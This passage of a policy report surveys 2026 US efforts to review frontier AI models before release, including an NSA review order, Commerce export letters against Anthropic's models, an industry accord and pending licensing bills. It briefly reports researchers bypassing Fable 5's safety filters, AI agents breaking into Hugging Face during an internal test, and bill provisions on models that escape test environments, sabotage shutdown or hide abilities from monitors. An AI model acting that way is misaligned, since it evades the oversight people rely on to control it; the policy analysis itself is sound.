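2. The NSA's director, after consulting other security officials and the White House science adviser, decides what level of skill makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing reaches that level.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
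5. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get the model early.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer that planned to give a model to banks on September 1 and to everyone else on November 1 would give officials access around August 2. Section 3 does not let the government postpone either date.

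A month is ample time to find weak filters, given that the British institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of an OpenAI chatbot, but it is short if the developer then has to rebuild the filters and test them again. The Congressional Research Service also warned that major developers might decline to take part, and that storing sensitive details about unreleased models in federal systems could attract attackers.

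A bank or hospital network that gets a strong hacking model early can find and fix holes in its own systems before criminals have the same tool. But the choice of partners also determines which organizations get the best available model weeks before some of their competitors, and the order gives no criteria for making that choice.

Section 3 of the order ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only that section, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The legal analysis site Just Security argued that even without the clause, Trump could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing in this order because he cited no statute that would allow it. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department turned to the export control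 laws.

### Three days of Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with filters added to block dangerous requests. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 itself only to vetted organizations, so anyone who got past Fable 5's filters would have something close to the restricted model.

Researchers reportedly found a way to do that almost immediately. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the administration about it on Thursday. Masnick (2026) pointed out on the blog Techdirt that Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Amazon therefore had a financial reason to keep quiet, which makes its warning more credible. The call does not show, however, that Fable 5 was easier to misuse than other companies' models.

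At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Commerce sent Anthropic an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs an export license for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before publishing a broader rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

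Anthropic could not comply with the letter by blocking foreign internet addresses, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The letter therefore covered a French engineer in Boston as well as one in Paris, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. A company that sells subscriptions may know where its customers are, but it rarely knows their citizenship. Anthropic said it had no feasible way to exclude only foreigners at such short notice, and it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, which the letter did not require.

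The government said it was worried that people could bypass the filters and use the model's full hacking abilities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks as examples. Anthropic answered that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. The British institute's findings support part of that answer, since it has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. But Fable 5 had stronger hacking abilities behind its filters than most models, because the first Mythos model had gone further in the institute's simulated attacks than any model before it.

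The letter also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations could use, so concern about the filters does not explain its inclusion. For that model, the question was which foreigners should have access. Commerce partly answered it on June 26, when Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown, the letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that it could deploy the model to a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained offline, so the less restricted model came back first, for users whom officials could check one by one.

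Commerce withdrew the license requirement on June 30. For the 18 days it was in force, two named models needed a US government license for export, but not for release to Americans. The letters are private, so outsiders can learn the terms only from Anthropic or from leaks.

### Whether Commerce had the power

The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown examined. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about that risk. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the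 letter also covered users in Canada and Britain.

Commerce also had to treat a model as something it can control. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one. The Biden administration's chip-diffusion rule had applied to weights, which a buyer or thief can copy and run, whereas an Anthropic customer receives only the model's answers.

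The department's older guidance also counted against it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce told companies that letting a customer use software on a remote server is not an export if the customer does not receive the code or its underlying technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that a user who can log in has only potential access to answers that do not exist yet, and that Commerce has said potential access is not a release of technology. Members of Congress have also introduced a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they think it lacks that power.

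The government can fairly reply that an attacker who rents a hacking tool over the internet does as much damage as one who owns it, and that its guidance predates such tools. If that argument succeeds, it could apply well beyond Anthropic. Commerce could use it against Chinese developers who rent American chips in other countries, which its chip controls have not stopped. Mayer Brown thinks it could also affect ordinary cloud companies, especially those that sell tools for finding software flaws.

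The courts may not settle the question soon. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Such cases are difficult because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual rules on court review of agencies. The letter has also been withdrawn, so the judge may have nothing left to block.

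Commerce could have used a more predictable method. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could use its holding category for newly controlled items to publish the technical features that make a model subject to export controls. Every developer could then check its model against the list before launch.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it then limited access to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes these partners as vetted by the government, which goes further than OpenAI's own wording. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone.

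On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch after a 12-day delay. OpenAI described the delay as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a "repeatable process" for later models.

The request went beyond the June order. Section 3 describes early access for the government and then for trusted partners, but contains no procedure for holding back a public launch until officials are satisfied. The framework was also unfinished. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it knew that Anthropic had lost its best products overnight two weeks earlier, and a 12-day delay was a small loss by comparison.

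The restrictions on the two American companies had no effect on models that anyone could download. On June 16, while Fable 5 was offline, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. An 18-day pause might help defenders repair a known flaw, but it is much shorter than the four to seven months by which downloadable models trail closed ones in hacking. Stratfor thought the new policy could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad, though delays this short probably had little effect on their own.

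### A rulebook that the public cannot read

The administration presented its framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on August 4, three days after the order's deadline. Officials said they would not publish the framework. Semafor reported that companies that were not at the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about, and that officials still planned a public event to promote the framework.

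Outsiders' knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended or heard about the meeting. In the Fortune article *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Her source said that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies review it.

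Officials reportedly asked for model versions as close to launch as possible. This lets reviewers examine what customers will get, but it also means that the government learns about a model late, after the company has tested it and probably used it internally for weeks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test, well before such a review would start.

Nolan, citing Axios, reports that companies would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit their own employees' use of it during the review. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, which a license for release would not. But the restriction would last at most a month and would begin after much of the internal use had happened.

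The review reportedly covers only closed models, which leaves out the Chinese open-weight releases that worry officials most. Those developers would not have joined a voluntary review, so the government loses little by excluding them. The exclusion may matter more to American companies that publish weights. Some told Nolan that they didn't know whether they could submit a model, and feared that customers would choose closed products that seemed to have government approval. Others noted that companies trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer obstacles. Both effects are plausible, and nobody yet has sales figures that would show which is larger.

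The framework was still private on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. British officials had reason to want an answer after the White House's September request to keep new models from their institute. The senior official's claim that this was US policy for every new frontier model is some of the best evidence that the administration expects to see every important American model first, regardless of what the framework makes optional.

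An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press argued that any threshold, public or classified, should serve only as a first screen. Officials would also need to test for dangerous abilities, watch for changes after training, consider how the developer releases the model, and update the criteria. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework does these things.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump signed an accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. News reports often call it the White House accord, but the document's title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

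- monitoring of its models during training and deployment, for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them

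The accord is broader than the June order in some respects, since it covers biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking and applies during training as well as after release. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and the government has no role in any of the four layers. The accord is a voluntary agreement to commission audits and doesn't require companies to wait for anyone's permission.

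The layers closely resemble the checks large American companies use for their financial accounts, which include internal controls, internal and outside auditors, and an audit committee of the board. For financial accounts, however, the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish false reporting, and a separate public body inspects the auditors. The accord includes neither form of public enforcement, although the signatories accept that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

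*Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Trump called the safety accord signed by six AI companies "morally binding" and thought the companies could monitor themselves without further regulation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes the accord as voluntary. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the US center test its models, was not one of the six.

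### The Super Intelligence Force up to December

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, five days after the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It can coordinate what these officials' agencies already do but cannot impose duties of its own.

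Clayton has no background in the technology industry, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), an AFP report carried by Khaleej Times. He did chair the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows how the government supervises companies that audit themselves.

The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. If that period began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027. The force is supposed to consult AI companies, consumers, religious groups and infrastructure operators, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). It will also look at how companies report breaches and hacks by AI systems and how the government could respond better under its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI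 Policy* (2026).

On December 3, members of the force met the six companies to set dates for carrying out the accord. The companies agreed to the timetable for internal teams, auditors and board committees. They also promised to announce by December 31 a process for controls that stop models from getting into systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report. They promised to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The White House did not announce what the standards would be, or any consequence for missing a date.

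### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. It argues that since the letter to Anthropic, every developer knows what may happen if it refuses a request, and that OpenAI's delay shows the threat works. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, also asked the open questions in Lawfare.

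Measured against the strict meaning of a license, the four episodes of 2026 differ a good deal.

| Episode | Whose consent did the developer need? | What stood behind it | Published standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12–30 | Commerce's, for access by any foreign person | Export law | None |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 8 | Nobody's by law, but OpenAI waited for officials to agree | A government request | None |
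| August framework | Nobody's by law, but officials can have up to 30 days with a model | The example of June | Withheld |
| September accord | Nobody's | The companies' promise | Four layers, without pass marks |

Only the first was legally a license, and the Commerce Department imposed it after release. The GPT-5.6 episode looked most like licensing in practice, because a company had a finished product and waited for approval to sell it. The claim is weakest for the accord, which the Center for American Progress had not seen when it published its article.

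The center accepts that the government can have the power to stop a model, but objects to one president holding that power alone and in secret. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It argues that under the present arrangement, officials could hypothetically choose the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back a company's model while approving that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

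The administration's relations with Anthropic make such fears easier to understand. In February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and the two sides have been fighting over it in court. This does not prove the June letter was retaliation, since officials had a specific warning about Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to hold back a model two weeks later. But OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after launch and had 90 minutes to comply. Officials have not publicly explained the difference.

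Critics who favor less regulation reached a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes AI licensing, told Semafor that Trump's team seemed likely to produce a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that was "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. He is right that it is more arbitrary, because Biden's order published its thresholds and the subjects companies had to report on, and gave officials no power to delay a release. Whether it is more burdensome depends on the company. Anthropic lost its most advanced models for more than two weeks, which is surely worse than filing a quarterly report, but most developers have had nothing to do with the new review.

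The libertarian Cato Institute focuses on the lack of limits on the government's power. It argues that the executive branch can declare a model unfit for release without meeting a set threshold, publishing its reasons or offering an appeal. Officials could then punish a company for a chatbot's political opinions on the pretext of security. Cato also suspects jawboning, in which officials use threats to get what they could not lawfully order. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), by another Cato analyst, is more favorable to the accord itself, calling it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation.

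An Anthropic customer sued over the June letter, so Cato overstates its case when it argues that a company has no way to turn to the courts. The more serious problem arises when nothing is in writing. OpenAI agreed to a request, so there was no order for a judge to review.

The June order rules out mandatory licensing in its review of models. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits Trump with eliminating Biden's AI policies and lists his own steps since then, such as the AI Action Plan, as proof that he favors innovation. On the day of the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not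 being first is high", arguing that falling behind China would add to the other dangers of AI.

In September, Michael also defended letting companies develop products and then enforcing existing laws if something goes wrong, and he doubted that any regulation would have prevented the Hugging Face attack (BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*). His position is coherent and fits the June letter better than critics acknowledge, because Commerce acted after release on a report of a specific danger and lifted the requirement within three weeks.

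Michael weakened that defense a month later. In The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, he said the government would use a range of executive tools against companies that do not cooperate. SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*, a fuller account in Korean, reports that he cited the June controls on Anthropic as an example. He did not limit the threat to companies that break a law or release a dangerous product, so a developer that declined to submit a model to the voluntary framework could reasonably think the threat applied to it too.

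The case for calling this licensing therefore rests mostly on a threat that no developer is known to have tested. The framework would look voluntary if a company released a covered model without review and nothing happened, but a letter from Commerce the next day would prove the critics right. Companies have good reason not to take that risk, so the uncertainty gives officials influence beyond what the order gives them.

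The arrangement would make a poor license because a developer in 2026 knows only that officials may want up to 30 days with its model. Larkfield, the invented company used to illustrate licensing, knew the standard it had to meet, the date by which the agency had to answer, and where to appeal. The administration could fix much of this without revealing the NSA's threshold by publishing which offices take part in a review, what happens if they have not finished by the thirtieth day, and how a company can challenge a request to wait.

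## Laws and bills that come close to licensing

In June 2026 Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission to give foreigners access to two of its models. The requirement lasted 18 days, and no other American rule in force has made a developer wait for permission in that way. Congress has not agreed on a federal framework, so developers answer to state laws and general statutes, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (July 2026). Neither the United States nor the European Union licenses frontier AI, but China requires something very similar before companies offer a chatbot to the public, and several bills in Congress would move the United States part of the way toward licensing.

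### Europe's notice and its power to recall

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold of 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. The deadline can fall before training starts, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

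Companies that sign the EU's July 2025 code of practice promise to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The office can ask questions about the report, but the company may launch the model without the office's approval.

The Commission has had stronger powers since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and ask for access to the source code. If a developer breaks the rules, or an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require changes or make the developer restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

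The Commission's powers resemble those a licensing authority has after it grants a license. It can attach conditions and take a model off the market, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. But the company may sell the model until the Commission objects. A recall would work only for closed models.

The act also exempts research, testing and development that a company does before it puts a model on the market. An accident like the one at Hugging Face could therefore happen before most of the European rules applied. A company that never offers a model in Europe does not have to notify anyone there.

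### China's filing before a public launch

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, as any popular chatbot could, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

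In practice, China's regulator treats its filing requirement as an approval process, though on paper it looks like notification. The general rules on algorithm filing even let a provider file within ten working days after its service starts. But Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to everyone on August 31, 2023, after the regulator had cleared it along with several competitors. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed the process, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024.

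China also has a published test with pass marks, which no American or European regime has. A technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The last condition stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

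The test's list of risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of people's rights. A pass mark of 90% may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but a model that gave usable help with 10% of requests to build a biological weapon would be a disaster. The filing process therefore shows that a government can run an approval system for hundreds of AI services, but it gives little evidence that a government could run one for the dangers that licensing advocates worry about.

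The requirement also applies to the public service, not the model behind it. A company may train a model of any size, use it internally and sell it only abroad without going through the process. A regulator that finds a violation can order the provider to suspend its service, which is equivalent to withdrawing a license.

### What the American states require

California came closest to banning dangerous releases in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

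The developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing an official's approval, and the attorney general could have sued if the developer got it wrong. An early version of the bill had developers certify their compliance to a new state agency, but legislators removed the agency in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

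The law that replaced it, SB 53, requires less. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but it can't stop a release.

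New York took a similar course. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and makes large developers register with a new office at the state's financial regulator. The state will learn who the developers are and whom to contact, but registration doesn't depend on the quality of their models.

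Illinois will require an independent compliance audit every year from 2028, according to a summary by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan can pass. Connecticut's law is narrower and covers internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers.

The three states that regulate frontier developers have settled on publication, reporting and audits. Two of them considered a ban on dangerous releases but dropped it. Under either ban, the developer would have been the first to decide whether a release was dangerous.

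### Five federal plans

Four bills in Congress and a draft that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would give the federal government more power than any state has. The table lists their main terms. S. 2938 is the 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

| Plan | Trigger | Examiner | Deadline | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
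| *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938 | Training above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | None for finishing a test | Developers outside the testing program may not release | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Training above 10^26 operations; more duties for bigger companies | Verifiers that Commerce licenses | A report at least every six months | Emergency order from the commerce secretary | In House committees since July 2026; its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |
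| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | A serious incident with an expensive, high-earning system | Homeland Security Department | Company reports within 15 days | Shutdown order after the incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee since July 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | First release or substantial modification of a covered model | National Security Agency | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | Release generally depends on following the agency's recommendations | In two House committees since November 2026 |
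| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Report within 72 hours of finding such a risk | A federal judge can suspend the model | Shown to lawmakers in October 2026 |

Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, and the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a licensing proposal that grew out of the framework by Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King, has already lapsed this way. The senators introduced it in late 2024, a few weeks before the previous Congress ended. It would have covered general-purpose models above 10^26 operations, and models built for biology, chemistry, nuclear work or hacking.

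### Bills that would act before release

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would forbid anyone to release an advanced AI system unless they take part in an evaluation program at the Energy Department. The program would offer classified tests, including attacks by testers as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors". Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and weights on request. No government tester is known to have that much access now.

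The release ban, however, depends on whether a developer participates in testing, not on the results. A developer whose model gave real help with a nerve agent would receive a formal report identifying the risk, and could then release the model. The bill also sets no deadline for a test, so a company might not know whether it counted as participating while the department was still working. The bill defines release as giving access outside the developer's custody, which includes publishing weights but not internal use.

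Licensing would come later, if at all. The Energy secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results, and the plan would have to recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements. The program would also draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalization. Starting with compulsory tests and writing the license afterwards is a sensible answer to the objection that nobody knows what a license should require. However, it would delay licensing by at least a year, and the testing program would expire after seven years. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that the sponsors saw bipartisan interest in addressing the riskiest AI even though the White House opposed heavy regulation. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025)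 recorded the bill's referral to committee, and the committee has not moved it since.

The American AI Security Act comes closer to a license. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA a covered model, with information about its training, safety tests and planned release, before the first launch and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider scope than the classified hacking tests under the June 2026 executive order.

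The company could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. That makes the recommendations work like license conditions. But if the government missed its deadline of 30 or 60 days, the company could go ahead, as drug companies could under the American law of 1938. Gottheimer told New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* that the bill wasn't about "stopping AI or stifling innovation", and the default fits that description. It also means that the bill is only as strong as the NSA's staffing. If developers submitted 15 models a year, the middle of Kumar and Manning's estimate for models near the frontier, and each review took the full 60 days:

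15 × 60 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5

The agency would have two or three models under review at any time, not counting modified versions, which seems manageable. But Commerce would write the rules on which models and modifications count, and a broad definition could easily multiply the work. Developers would then have a reason to submit several versions at once.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He has a point about the clearances, since a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may reveal how to build one. But this secrecy means that a company disputing an NSA recommendation might not be allowed to see the test behind it. MeriTalk mentions neither a published standard nor an appeal in its account of the bill, and without them the NSA could make demands that no outsider could check.

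### Licensing the examiner

Several governments are reluctant to license developers but willing to license the people who check them. Under California's 2026 laws on outside verifiers and auditors, for example, the state approves or registers the examiners, but developers need no permission to train or release a model.

The FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would license "independent verification organizations". An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would get developers to fix the problems it finds. The under secretary would have to judge every part of the plan adequate before granting the license. Grounds for revoking it would include a misleading plan, a loss of independence and methods made obsolete by new technology.

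Once licensed, the verifier would work for the largest developers, which would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. A full cycle would go like this:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the company and the government at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier what it will fix.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier states whether those fixes are enough.
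4. Within 30 days of the original report, the company sends the government a summary with the verifier's opinion.

Sending the first report to the company and officials at the same time is a good provision because it prevents the company from negotiating the wording before officials see it. The verifier would also cover internal use, but it could not delay a launch. A company could receive a bad report, promise fixes that the verifier considers inadequate, and keep selling.

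The bill requires verifiers, but not developers, to get a license in advance. A verifier can lose its license if models it has checked turn out to be unsafe, unless it identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and the developer failed to make it. This gives verifiers a strong incentive to write down every doubt. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct, and following the government's rules would be a complete defense.

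The verifiers would measure companies against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that, since they might have to weigh cheaper software against a small chance of an epidemic. The under secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements, which might resolve some of these disagreements. For companies below the top tier, the bill requires only that an outside firm, which needs no license, audit each year whether they follow their own published framework.

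The bill's one rule that sounds like a license for developers is a registration requirement, much like New York's. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a fee paid. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and contains nothing about the model. The government has no power to reject a complete statement. Ignoring the rule would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, about 1% of what the smallest company in that tier spends on AI in a year.

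### Bills that would act in an emergency

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model, including its development and internal use. The secretary would first have to find an imminent risk that the model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk would have to come from the model helping with a weapon, committing an attack or crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

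Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. Unless the danger is too close to allow it, the company will already have had notice and a chance to fix the problem. It has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide. The provisional order ends by April 15 unless the secretary replaces it with a final one, which requires written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The company can then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and someone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

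Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until a final one existed, and the department that issued the order would run the hearing in the meantime. June's license requirement for Anthropic's models would have begun and ended within the term of a provisional order. The bill does forbid a second provisional order on the same facts, which limits how often a secretary could use one.

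An order would apply to modified copies of the model and, unless it exempted them, to later models trained largely on the model's output. It would therefore cover distilled models, which compute thresholds miss. The bill binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not stop an outsider from distilling a model through an ordinary account.

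The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Its sponsors presumably meant to prevent another letter like June's, but Commerce could easily avoid the clause. It could cite a smaller danger, or a risk of foreign military use, and rely on export law as before, so the clause would constrain officials most when the danger was greatest.

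*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that the bill would inform the government of many incidents but let it act only on large ones. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and most kinds of incident would count even if they caused no harm. One such kind is loss of control, which the analysis takes to include any model breaking out of its test environment. An order to stop would require the prospect of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face would therefore probably have led to a report and possibly an extra assessment, which the under secretary can demand at any time, but it is doubtful that it would have justified an order to stop.

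The AI Kill Switch Act sets the bar for harm lower, at ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from behavior nobody intended. A system that sabotages its own shutdown or hides its abilities from a monitor would also qualify, even if it caused no harm. In either case, the incident must already have happened outside structured testing. The homeland security secretary could then order the company to slow the system down, disable a capability or switch it off. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. A request left unanswered for five days would count as refused, which is harsh but lets the company go to court without waiting longer.

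Anthropic's draft uses nearly the same threshold of harm as the FRONTIER Act and differs mainly in who decides. According to CNA, relaying a Politico report, evaluators register with Commerce, and the laboratories may pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If they find an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control, they have 72 hours to tell the department. Commerce could then ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model, which no other part of the government could do.

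Requiring a judge's approval first protects a company against a hostile official, and Anthropic has had reason to want that protection since the Pentagon and Commerce both acted against it in 2026. Courts can issue temporary orders within hours, so the delay need not be dangerous. It is less clear whether a judge could assess a technical claim about a model that quickly, with the company's experts on one side and classified evidence on the other. The judge would probably defer to whichever side had tested the model, so the evaluators' competence would matter more than the choice of court.

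Anthropic now accepts a government power to stop a model. It told The Business Times (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*) that its draft bill sets out proposals it had been promoting since June and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". A year earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked Congress for disclosure of test methods and safety plans before release, according to Biometric Update.

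### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Democrats would be up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

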